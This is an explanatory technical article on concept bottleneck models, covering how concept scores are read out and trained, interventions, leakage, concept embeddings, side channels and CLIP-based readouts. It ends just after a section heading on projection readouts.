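# Concept bottleneck models: how concept scores are read out, and how accuracy and interpretability change with the number of concepts and the task

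## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what is a concept readout?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes its prediction in two steps. It first scores an input on a list of concepts, which are properties with human-readable names such as "red beak" or "striped wing", and then computes a label from those scores alone. An ordinary neural network computes a label from pixels using intermediate numbers that have no names. Researchers build CBMs so that a person can see which concept scores a prediction is based on, and can correct the prediction when one of the scores is wrong.

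For example, a small CBM might classify a photograph of a northern cardinal as one of three red bird species. An image network turns the photograph into a vector of several hundred unnamed features. A second computation turns that vector into three concept scores between 0 and 1. For each species, a final linear classifier multiplies each score by a weight and adds the products. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

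| Concept | Score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for summer tanager | Weight for scarlet tanager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red breast | 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| crest | 0.8 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| black wing | 0.1 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| Sum of score × weight | | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The cardinal has the highest total, so the model outputs "cardinal". The products also explain the prediction. The crest added 2.4 to the cardinal's total and the red breast added 1.8, while the black-wing score subtracted 0.2. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024), which used an object detector to help train a CBM, defines a concept's contribution to a class as this product of score and weight.

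### Notation, and the two choices behind a readout

Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What’s in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, split the model into three functions:

z = g(x),  c = h(z),  y = f(c)

Here x is the input, and g is the backbone, usually a large pretrained network, which produces a feature vector z. The function h maps z to c, a vector of K concept scores, one for each concept in the concept set. The head f maps c to a label y. The readout is the computation that produces the concept scores. It is h alone when a separate backbone supplies the features, but includes both g and h when a single system maps the image directly to scores.

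A readout involves choosing which concepts to use and what each one means, which Knab and colleagues call concept semantics, and choosing how to detect each concept in data, which they call concept grounding. They argue that earlier work had mostly left this difference implicit. Either choice can fail on its own. The concept list in the cardinal model omits the black face mask, which would help to identify the bird, and improving the crest detector doesn't make up for that. The crest detector might also respond to a leaf that sticks up behind the bird's head, even though "crest" is a sensible concept to list.

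Most systems start with a fixed list of concepts and then learn to detect them, which the survey calls top-down. In bottom-up systems, an algorithm first finds recurring patterns in the features, and a person or a language model then names them. "Grounding" in the survey is also a broader term than spatial grounding, which concerns only whether a score depends on the part of the image that shows the concept.

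The form of the score varies too. Models with soft concepts pass real-valued scores to the head, models with hard concepts pass only yes or no, and some models pass a vector for each concept, called a concept embedding. In the survey, soft scores and linear heads dominate. More than 80% of the papers work only with images, so most of what researchers know about CBMs is about image classification.

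A CBM's design assumes that y ⊥ x | c, meaning that once the true concepts c are known, the input x provides no further information about the label y. This assumption can fail even though the model's output depends on x only through the predicted concept scores. For example, if two species had the same correct yes-or-no answers for breast, crest and wing, no head could use those answers to tell them apart. A concept set with such gaps is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concept sets are usually incomplete in practice, because concept labels are costly and nobody can list in advance every property a task will need.

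### Three ways to train the model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the approach its current name and form. Their method converts almost any neural network by resizing one layer to K units and adding a loss that trains each unit to match one annotated concept. The training data are triples of an input x, its true concepts c and its label y. Here ĉ denotes the predicted concepts, L_C the loss on a single concept and L_Y the loss on the label. Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes.

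Independent training fits the readout and the head separately. The readout minimises the sum of L_C(ĉ_j, c_j) over all examples and concepts j. The head minimises the sum of L_Y(f(c), y) over all examples, with the true concepts c as its input. At test time the head receives predicted concepts instead, which it was not trained on.

Sequential training fits the readout in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the head on the readout's output by minimising the sum of L_Y(f(ĉ), y). This lets the head adapt to the readout's typical errors.

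Joint training fits everything at once, by minimising the sum over examples of

L_Y(f(ĉ), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(ĉ_j, c_j)

The weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors. As λ approaches zero, concept errors stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. As λ approaches infinity, joint training approaches sequential training. At values in between, the label loss can shift scores away from the concepts they are named after if that helps predict the label. Knab and colleagues associate joint training with scores that carry unintended information, and independent training with corrections that work better, though independent training needs concept labels for both halves of the model.

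### The founding experiment

The idea is older than the name "concept bottleneck model". Koh and colleagues trace it to attribute-based systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals. End-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than those systems. Koh and colleagues tested, on two tasks, whether a modern network with a concept bottleneck would still be less accurate than an end-to-end one.

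The first used 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The model predicted ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used them to predict the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists had graded these concepts for each X-ray and use them when they assign the severity grade. The source data had 18 concepts, but the team dropped eight that were each absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays, after finding that these rare concepts made the severity prediction less accurate.

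The second task used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which has since become the most used test for CBMs. Crowdworkers had annotated the photographs with 312 attributes, but their answers were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species (if more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow received "black wing") and kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. This reduced the noise, but the labels now describe the species rather than the individual photograph. A crow whose wings are outside the frame is still labelled "black wing", so a readout can reduce its training loss by recognising the species and predicting that species' attributes.

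The results, with root mean square error for the X-rays and the share of wrong answers for the birds, were these:

| Model | X-ray severity error | X-ray concept error | CUB species error | CUB concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

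A standard network has no concept layer, so the team measured its concept errors by fitting linear models to its internal features after training. On X-rays, the bottleneck did not worsen predictions, and the sequential and joint models beat the standard network. Koh and colleagues also call the bird results comparable, but this understates the gap for the independent and sequential models, which made over a third more errors than the standard network. Joint training closed most of that gap.

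Attributes in CUB are absent about nine times as often as they are present, so a readout that always answered "absent" would have a concept error of only about 10%. The F1 score is therefore more informative than the error rate. It combines the share of "present" answers that are right with the share of present attributes found, and it was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the linear models on the standard network's features.

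The team chose the λ that gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for CUB. The two values are closer in effect than they look because the formula sums over concepts, so λ multiplies 112 terms on CUB and only ten on the X-rays.

The X-ray task also showed a saving in data. A sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the dataset performed about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. No such saving appeared on CUB, where the standard and joint models were ahead of the other two at every dataset size. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from linear regression. Let d be the dimension of the input, σ_C² the variance of the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² that of the noise in the label. With a very large training set, the error above the achievable minimum satisfies

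(excess error of independent CBM) / (excess error of standard model) ≤ ((K/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

If K is a tenth of d and the concepts are a tenth as noisy as the label, the bound is about 0.18. So a few clean concepts help most when the label is noisy. The derivation assumes that the concepts are enough to predict the label, which is more plausible for a grade that radiologists assign using those concepts than for a label that names one of 200 bird species.

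In a final test, the team pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one type of scene in training and shuffling the pairings at test time. The standard network's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48% to 50% for the three CBMs. Many species share each concept, so a concept appears against many backgrounds during training and its detector is less likely to depend on any one of them.

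### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a corrected one and recomputes the label. Suppose a second cardinal has flattened its crest, and the readout scores "crest" at 0.1 with the other scores unchanged. The totals become 1.9 for the cardinal and 2.4 for the summer tanager, so the model wrongly outputs "summer tanager". If a birder sets "crest" to 1, the totals become 4.6 and 0.6, and the label changes to "cardinal" without retraining. The edit changes only a number inside the model, so it does not show what would happen if someone altered the bird or cured the bone spur.

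On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. Two corrections per image reduced the severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model gained the most from a full set of corrections because its head had been trained on true concepts. In the sequential and joint bird models, the head takes the raw score before the sigmoid function maps it to between 0 and 1. No finite raw score corresponds to exactly 1, so the team substituted the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that such a substitution has no sound basis, because a raw score may encode more than its concept, and overwriting it changes that other information too.

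Correcting a concept score to its true value can make the prediction worse. Koh and colleagues saw this on the X-rays with a joint model at λ = 0.01, whose scores had drifted from the annotated concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call this effect intervention harm and define it as the rise in expected label loss after a given set of corrections. They point out that a model may have hundreds of concepts while a user will check only a handful, so partial correction is what matters in practice. Good results after correcting every concept do not rule out harm from correcting only some of them.

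### Leakage

Leakage is label information in concept scores beyond what the named concepts contain. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built an example in which the named concepts contain no label information. They trained a readout for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" on images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, that included no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are false for every image, so a head that used the true values could only guess whether a digit is odd or even, and would be right 50% of the time. A head trained on the soft scores was right 69% of the time. The score for "is a 4" varies with an image's distance from the boundary between 4s and everything else, and that distance differs between, for example, a 9 and a 2. The training was sequential, so the readout never received the odd-or-even labels.

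Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much one variable reveals about another. In these terms Espinosa Zarlenga defines task leakage for concept j as

I(Ĉ_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y)

where Ĉ_j is the model's representation of the concept, C_j the true concept and Y the label. For the digits the right-hand side is zero. A second kind, inter-concept leakage, replaces the label Y with another concept: the "crest" score reveals more about "black wing" than the true presence of a crest does. Almudévar and colleagues locate the cause in the training objective. It requires each score to contain its concept and never requires it to contain nothing else, so in the worst case a concept's representation could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

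Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the concept set is incomplete, a model needs some leakage for good accuracy, and that leakage can be benign if predictions still improve as users correct concepts. Verghese and colleagues accept the goal of benign leakage but prove that the two conditions he proposed do not guarantee it. Even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting them, a correction can still do arbitrarily large harm.

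### Readouts without concept labels

The original method requires a person to annotate concepts for every training example. Three kinds of pretrained or separately trained models have since replaced much of this manual annotation.

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that place matching images and texts close together in one vector space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Training raised the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowered that of mismatched pairs. A readout can then score a photograph for "striped wing" by comparing the photograph's vector with the phrase's vector.

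A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. A researcher can ask it directly, "Does this bird have a striped wing?", or use its answers as labels to train a smaller readout.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents a feature vector z using a few active units from a large learned dictionary. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) computes the units as u = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(z − b_D) + b_E), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and reconstructs the features with a second linear map, ẑ = W_Dᵀu + b_D. Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the units, which keeps most of them at zero. Ideally, each unit then responds to one recognisable pattern. Training doesn't name the units, so De Santis and colleagues used the multimodal model GPT-4.1 to name them.

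### Two budgets that share a name

Once a language model or an SAE supplies the concepts, a list of thousands costs little, and "how many concepts does the model use?" becomes ambiguous. A limit on K, the size of the concept set, restricts the vocabulary of the whole model. A limit on concepts per prediction restricts how much of that vocabulary bears on one answer. Srivastava and colleagues measure the latter through the head, with the number of effective concepts (NEC). For M classes and head weights W,

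NEC = (1/M) Σ_i Σ_j 1[W_ij ≠ 0]

which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. In the cardinal model all nine weights are nonzero, so K and NEC are both 3. A model with 1,000 concepts and five nonzero weights for each class has K = 1,000 and NEC = 5. Srivastava and colleagues report accuracy at NEC = 5 on the ground that a user can inspect five concepts without much effort. They prefer this limit to a small K, which may exclude concepts that some classes need.

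NEC can understate how many concepts affect a prediction. With 200 species and five concepts for each, a model can use up to 1,000 different concepts, and its prediction depends on the scores of all 200 species. Other researchers count the concepts that are active for a particular image, and *Clarity* (2026) describes a model that limits this number for each example. The two per-prediction limits are not interchangeable. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), an older model called LF-CBM had an accuracy of 39.7% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, at a budget of five concepts. Also keeping only its highest concept activations reduced accuracy to 25.0%. The same paper uses K for the per-prediction budget, while Knab and colleagues and many others use K for the size of the whole concept set. Knab and colleagues also criticise many papers for reporting accuracy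 without accounting for set size, which favours models with larger sets.

### What "interpretable" could mean

Knab and colleagues found no commonly accepted definition of interpretability in the CBM literature. The term is used for at least four properties. One is that the model uses few concepts, so a person can read the whole explanation. Another is that its concept scores are correct, so a score such as "crest 0.8" is given to birds that have crests. A third is that the evidence for each score is local, so the crest score depends on the top of the head and not on the branch behind it. A fourth is that predictions can be corrected, so a user who fixes a wrong score gets a better label.

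A model can have some of these properties and lack the others. The cardinal model would still be short and easy to read if its crest detector were worthless. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), which tests more than accuracy, found that CBMs with accurate concepts and labels can still have weak spatial grounding. Accurate concept scores also do not ensure that predictions are easy to correct. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small three-layer network in their X-ray head with a single linear layer, which is easier to read, concept and label accuracy stayed about the same. Corrections by the simulated radiologist helped less, however, and they could not explain why.

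## Should a concept be a number, a yes or no, a distribution or a vector?

The designer has to choose what the head receives for each concept. It can be a probability (for example, that a bird has a crest), a yes or no, a value drawn from a joint distribution over all the concepts, or a vector. The choice affects accuracy, how much information about the image reaches the head beyond the named concepts, and what happens when a user corrects a mistake.

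### Soft scores and hard decisions

A soft score includes the readout's confidence, which is useful because a crest score of 0.55 is weaker evidence for a cardinal than a score of 0.99. But it can also leak label information, as when the "is a 4" score leaked whether a digit was odd or even.

A hard model passes the head only zeros and ones. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train the head on the true concepts. At test time they draw yes-or-no answers from the readout's probabilities and average the head's output over the draws:

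p(y | x) = E_{c ~ p(c|x)} [ p(y | c) ]

With 200 draws, a crest probability of 0.8 gives the head "yes" about 160 times and "no" about 40 times. Confidence still affects the prediction, but the head never receives the number 0.8, so it cannot learn to exploit its exact value.

A synthetic task in *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) shows how much soft scores can add to accuracy. The concepts are the signs of three hidden random numbers, and the label is the sign of the sum of the first two. The true concepts determine the label only when those two signs agree, which happens half the time, so a head that uses only them has an expected accuracy of at most 75%. A model that thresholded its scores at 0.5 reached 78% on a small test set. The same model reached 98% with soft scores, because a soft score also reflects how far its number is from zero.

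The difference is smaller on photographs. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained soft and hard models with the same image networks. The soft models reached 67.5% accuracy on CUB and the hard models 67.3%. On CIFAR-100, the soft models reached 39.3% and the hard models 38.0%. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that hard, yes-or-no answers can still leak label information through concepts that are irrelevant to the task.

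Soft scores can also mislead anyone who reads the explanation as a list of present and absent concepts. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, altered images almost invisibly so that a CBM's label changed while all its yes-or-no concept predictions stayed the same. The attack succeeded on 57.4% of CUB test images. The head receives only the scores, so the attack must have worked through score shifts too small to flip any concept. The CUB model had learned the concepts badly, making 15 or more mistakes on about half the images. But the attack also succeeded on 35.5% and 26.6% of images in two synthetic datasets of coloured shapes, where the model had learned the concepts properly.

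### Hard models that link the concepts

An ordinary readout predicts each concept separately. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and the readout gives each a probability of 0.5. A hard model then samples both fur and scales a quarter of the time and neither another quarter, although these combinations are impossible. Separate predictions also require extra corrections, because a user who confirms the fur has to rule out the scales as well.

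Havasi and colleagues addressed this with an autoregressive readout, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses the earlier answers as inputs for the later ones:

p(c | x) = Π_k p(c_k | x, c_1, …, c_{k−1})

A correction to an early concept feeds directly into the later ones. To update earlier concepts, the method weights each draw by the probability of the corrected value given the concept values before it in that draw. Suppose the model first gives "scales" a probability of 0.3, and the user then confirms "fur". If fur has a probability of 0.02 on a scaly animal and 0.6 on any other, the probability of scales falls to 0.3 × 0.02 / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.01.

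On CUB they counted a prediction of the concepts as right only if all 112 were right at once:

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential training | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

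The joint model at λ = 0.01 classified the species correctly four times in five but almost never predicted all the concepts correctly. Havasi and colleagues attribute the weak concept accuracy of soft models to leakage, but leakage cannot explain the first row, because the independent soft model's readout has the same training objective as the hard model's and never receives a species label. The hard model trained for 150 epochs (passes through the data) and the soft ones for 60, which may account for much of the 20-point gap. The hard models also had a two-layer head, while the soft ones had a linear one. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, in which links between concepts added 13 points of concept accuracy and two points of species accuracy.

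CUB probably overstates the benefit of any method that learns which concepts occur together. After the majority vote, every bird of a species has the same concept labels, and Opsahl and Antun found that a simple classifier given the true concept labels identified the species every time. Learning which concepts occur together is therefore close to learning the list of species. Havasi and colleagues also predicted a warning score for hospital patients from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". On that task, the autoregressive readout raised full concept accuracy only from 38.7% to 41.0% and label accuracy from 46.6% to 48.5%, and each epoch took about six times as long.

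Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid the fixed order. Their readout predicts a joint normal distribution over the logits, which are the raw scores before the sigmoid function σ:

η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)),  P(c_j = 1 | η_j) = σ(η_j)

The covariance matrix Σ records which concepts tend to rise and fall together. It can be the same for all images, which gives one table of relations that a person can inspect, or the network can predict a new one for each image. The head still receives yes-or-no draws. When a user corrects a set S of concepts, the method moves their logits from μ_S to new values η′_S, and the expected logits of the other concepts become

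μ_other + Σ_other,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S)

In an example with invented numbers, the readout gives a yellow warbler a mean logit of −1 for "yellow body" and −0.5 for "yellow crown", with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The user sets "yellow body" to yes. The method then chooses the logit that makes this answer most likely within a confidence region around the prediction. At the 99% level the region extends 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, so the body's logit rises to 1.58. The crown's logit rises by 0.8 × 2.58, to about 1.56, and the probability at that logit is 0.83, up from 0.38. Vandenhirtz and colleagues prefer this to substituting a fixed percentile of the training scores, because the substitution would push related concepts in the wrong direction if the original prediction were already beyond that percentile.

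Park objects that the other concepts respond to the chosen logit rather than to the user's answer. In the example, the shift would be just as large if the readout had already leaned towards yellow. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Park found that the accuracy of stochastic CBMs dropped after the first few corrections. Park's alternative describes each image as a mixture of typical concept profiles. A correction uses Bayes' rule to change only the profiles' weights. Suppose two profiles are equally likely, the first with probabilities of 0.8 for a yellow body and 0.9 for a yellow crown, the second with 0.2 and 0.1. Confirming the yellow body changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, and the probability of a yellow crown rises from 0.5 to 0.74. With 900 concepts, a concept layer with ten profiles also had far fewer parameters than a stochastic layer that predicts a covariance matrix for each image (243,000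 compared with 104 million).

In Park's simulated corrections, the user always gave the value of the concept the model was least sure of. Five answers on CUB raised species accuracy to 96.9% with profiles, 87.5% with a stochastic CBM and 76.8% with an ordinary hard CBM. The species-level labels help here too, since up to 200 profiles can nearly amount to a list of the 200 species. On CIFAR-10, the three models' accuracies, averaged over all numbers of corrections, were much closer, at 84.5%, 83.0% and 81.9% respectively.

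Linked concepts can also spread a user's mistakes. When Park made 20% of the answers on CUB wrong, the average accuracy of all three models fell to about 82% or 83%. The profile model recovered to 93.7% once it accounted for the error rate, because a wrong answer that conflicts with the others then hardly changes the weights. This adjustment requires a reasonable estimate of how often users err. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes another approach in its review of earlier work, which leaves the readout unchanged and trains an additional network to revise all the concepts after each correction.

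### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues went the other way and gave each concept more room. In their concept embedding model (CEM), a backbone turns the image into features h. For each concept j, two small layers turn h into two vectors of width m, one for "present" (c⁺) and one for "absent" (c⁻). A scoring function, which all concepts share, computes the probability p that the concept is present from the two vectors together. The concept's embedding is the mixture

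c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

The model concatenates the K embeddings, and a linear head computes the label from them. Training is joint, and the concept loss applies to each p.

Suppose m = 2 and that for one photograph the vectors for "crest" are c⁺ = (2, 1) and c⁻ = (−1, 0), with p = 0.8. The embedding is 0.8·(2, 1) + 0.2·(−1, 0) = (1.4, 0.8). If the head's weights for "cardinal" are 1 and 0.5, the crest adds 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8 to the cardinal's total. If a birder sees no crest and sets p to 0, the embedding becomes c⁻ = (−1, 0), and the crest subtracts 1 from the total.

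In an ordinary CBM, setting "crest" to 0 removes everything the score contained. But in a CEM, the vector c⁻ is computed from the image. A second photograph might have c⁻ = (1, 2), in which case the absence of a crest would add 2 to the cardinal's total. The user would see the same explanation for both photographs, a crest probability of 0.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use a method called RandInt, which simulates corrections during training to make them work better. Each time the model processes an image, each p has a 25% chance of being replaced with the concept's true value, 0 or 1. When this happens, the label loss updates only the vector that matches the true value, so c⁻ is trained to help predict the label when the concept is absent.

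They compared five models on three synthetic tasks and two sets of photographs, with five training runs each. The "extra units" model adds unnamed numbers to a soft CBM until its bottleneck is as wide as the CEM's. The standard network has the same architecture but is trained without concept labels.

| Task | Hard | Soft | Soft with extra units | CEM | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
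| XOR | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Trigonometry | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Dot | 48.0% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| CUB | 67.1% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 26.8% |

Trigonometry is the task with the signs of hidden numbers. The gains on XOR and Dot have different causes. In XOR, the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. The concepts determine the label, but a linear head cannot compute this rule from them, so the embeddings must do part of the computation. In Dot, the label is whether two random arrows point in broadly the same direction, and each concept records which side of a line one arrow falls on. Two arrows on the same side are within 90 degrees of each other only three times in four, so even a perfect head given the true concepts would be right only 75% of the time. The CEM's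 97% accuracy therefore depends on information that the concepts do not contain, which is leakage in the sense used here.

On CUB, the CEM was more accurate than the standard network. Its lead over the soft CBM is less certain because their 95% intervals overlap slightly (75.9% to 78.1% for the CEM and 70.4% to 76.3% for the soft CBM). The CelebA task sorts celebrity faces into 256 classes defined by eight yes-or-no attributes, but the models received only six of these attributes as concepts, so the concepts alone can only narrow each face down to four classes.

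### Why K concepts can mean K·m numbers

The head of a CEM with K concepts and vectors of width m receives K·m numbers, while the head of an ordinary CBM with the same concepts receives only K. On CUB, with 112 concepts and vectors of width 16, that is 1,792 numbers instead of 112, and a linear head for 200 species has 358,400 weights instead of 22,400.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained a CEM on CUB with only 28 randomly chosen concepts. Its species accuracy was 76.8%, almost the same as the 77.1% with all 112. The 28 embeddings held 448 numbers, and linear models trained on those numbers predicted the 84 withheld concepts with 94.3% accuracy. The same test on an equally wide soft model with extra units gave 91.8%.

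The team takes this result as evidence that the embeddings are interpretable. It also fits the definition of inter-concept leakage, since vectors named after 28 properties contain information about some of the other 84. The team's inspection of the embedding for "has white wings" also suggests leakage. The vectors formed one cluster for birds with white wings and another for birds without, and within each cluster birds of the same species were close together.

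Their measure of interpretability, the concept alignment score, does not penalise this extra content. It groups images by their embedding for one concept and checks whether each group shares the concept's true label. On CUB the CEM scored 86.1 out of 100 and the soft CBM 80.8, but the standard network, which has no named concepts, scored 82.1. Almudévar and colleagues argue that CEMs may be less interpretable than ordinary CBMs because richer representations tend to amplify leakage.

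In 2023, Kim and colleagues introduced probabilistic CBMs, which replace each embedding with a normal distribution over vectors. The distribution's spread can represent uncertainty about a concept, which a wider embedding alone does not. Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that the covariance matrix is diagonal, so the model cannot represent links between concepts, and they expect corrections to work about as well as in a CEM.

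### Correcting an embedding

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested corrections by setting randomly chosen concepts to their true values. On CUB, they corrected the concepts in 28 groups of mutually exclusive attributes. CEMs trained with RandInt improved much more when corrected than CEMs trained without it. The model with extra units hardly improved, since its head could still use the unnamed numbers. On CelebA, the CEM gained far more than the ordinary CBMs. On CUB, where the concepts determine the species, most ordinary soft CBMs gained more from accurate corrections than the CEM did.

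Simulating random corrections during training seems to be essential to these results. Park trained a CEM on CUB without them, and it averaged 87.5% accuracy over a full series of corrections, compared with 96.0% for a plain hard CBM. Adding Park's concept profiles to the same CEM raised the average to 99.3%. The intervention-aware CEM, a later variant from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2023), extends training for corrections and, according to Vandenhirtz and colleagues, also learns a policy for choosing which concept to correct next.

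When the team also gave the models wrong corrections, a CEM withstood a few of them better than ordinary CBMs did, which the team presents as a safeguard against human error. They suggest that the vector for the wrong state still contains information about the label. If so, the robustness has a drawback, because a prediction that stays the same after a false statement about the bird's wings cannot depend much on the named property.

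### Side channels

A side channel lets information reach the label without passing through the named concepts. The extra unnamed units above are one example. Opsahl and Antun use another, a skip connection that carries image features around the concept layer. They prioritized accuracy over interpretability, and their models generally beat both an ordinary CBM and a standard network when training images were scarce.

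Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe all such models with one formula:

p(y | x) = Σ_{c,z} p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

Here z is whatever travels through the side channel. A CEM fits the formula if c is the set of probabilities and z is the set of c⁺ and c⁻ vectors. Debot and Marra then run the model a second time with p(z | x) replaced by a distribution p(z) that does not depend on the image, so that the image can affect the label only through the concepts. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two runs give the same label. With 1,000 test images, the statistical bound they use places the true score within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured one, 95% of the time. (Their own example gives two points, which does not follow from the formula.)

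They tested five designs, including CEMs, on CelebA and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on digit addition with a flexible head, where the concepts are sufficient without the side channel. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two runs raised the scores and made the models respond more to corrections. The loss of accuracy was sometimes small. For the CelebA label "young", the penalty lowered a linear model's accuracy from 84.94% to 84.75% and moved its largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair".

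On digit addition, models with a linear head were accurate only when they depended on the side channel, for the same reason that a linear head fails at XOR. A head that is easier to read can therefore make a model rely more on side-channel values that nobody can interpret. The SIS does not detect leakage inside the concept scores, because the second run leaves those scores in place.

### When the concept set is incomplete

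The best argument for a side channel is that concept sets are often incomplete. Training cannot then raise a hard model's accuracy above a certain limit, and a soft model can exceed that limit only through leakage. Havasi and colleagues argue that a separate channel for the missing information is better. They trained autoregressive models on subsets of the CUB concepts and added 100 unnamed yes-or-no units, which closed the accuracy gap to a soft joint model. When they averaged out the unnamed units at test time, accuracy returned to that of a model without them, so a user can choose for each prediction whether to allow the extra information.

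They also estimate how much is missing, with a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is the information that the concepts contain about the label, as a share of what the concepts and the image contain about it together. A score of 1 means the image adds nothing. Debot and Marra note that a high C does not show that the model relies on its concepts, because it may use its side channel even when the concepts are enough.

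Corrections stayed effective in this design, unlike in the model with extra units that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested. Much of the difference probably comes from training. Havasi and colleagues trained the head on the true concepts and 100 binary units, while the other model's head learned from predicted concepts and, on CUB, 1,680 real-valued units.

A side channel can also be much narrower. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) keeps a small set of readable formulas that predict the label from the concepts alone, and uses the image to choose among them. A person can inspect every formula in advance. The choice still lets some information bypass the concepts, but if the model picks one of M formulas outright, that is at most log₂ M bits, or three bits for eight formulas.

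## How are concept scores read from models that match images with text?

CLIP places matching images and phrases close together, so it can score concepts that nobody has annotated. Researchers get these scores by comparing the image with the phrase directly, projecting the image's features onto a concept direction, training a new layer to reproduce CLIP's scores, or writing the image's vector as a sum of a few phrase vectors.

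### Direct similarity

The simplest readout needs no training. If v is CLIP's vector for an image and t_j is its vector for the phrase that names concept j, the concept score is the dot product

c_j = v · t_j

which equals the cosine similarity when both vectors have length 1. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, built a CBM called LaBo on this readout. Most of their method concerns the choice of phrases. The language model GPT-3 wrote 500 sentences about each class, a smaller model cut them into short phrases, and the team deleted the class names. An algorithm then selected up to 50 phrases per class. It favoured phrases that CLIP matches with only a few classes, and it also favoured variety, so that the 50 phrases did not all describe the same feature. For the 200 species in CUB, 50 phrases each makes 10,000 concepts.

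LaBo's head is linear, but a softmax makes each class's weights positive and sum to 1. A concept therefore can't subtract from a class's total as "black wing" did for the cardinal. The weights between a class and the phrases written for it start training at a higher value.

With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for a linear probe (a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image vectors). With all the training images, LaBo reached 85.7% and the probe 87.4%. Much of LaBo's lead with one image per class probably comes from its starting weights, which already link each class to its description.

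Yang and colleagues also took the ten images that CLIP scored highest for a concept and asked crowdworkers which ones the concept described. On average, the workers selected only 14.1% of the images. When the team chose phrases at random instead of using the selection algorithm, the share rose to 22.5%, although accuracy fell slightly. They suggest that the algorithm tends to select specific, compound phrases, which CLIP has more trouble recognising. Low-resolution photographs in the two CIFAR datasets also made the workers' task harder.

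### Projection onto a concept direction

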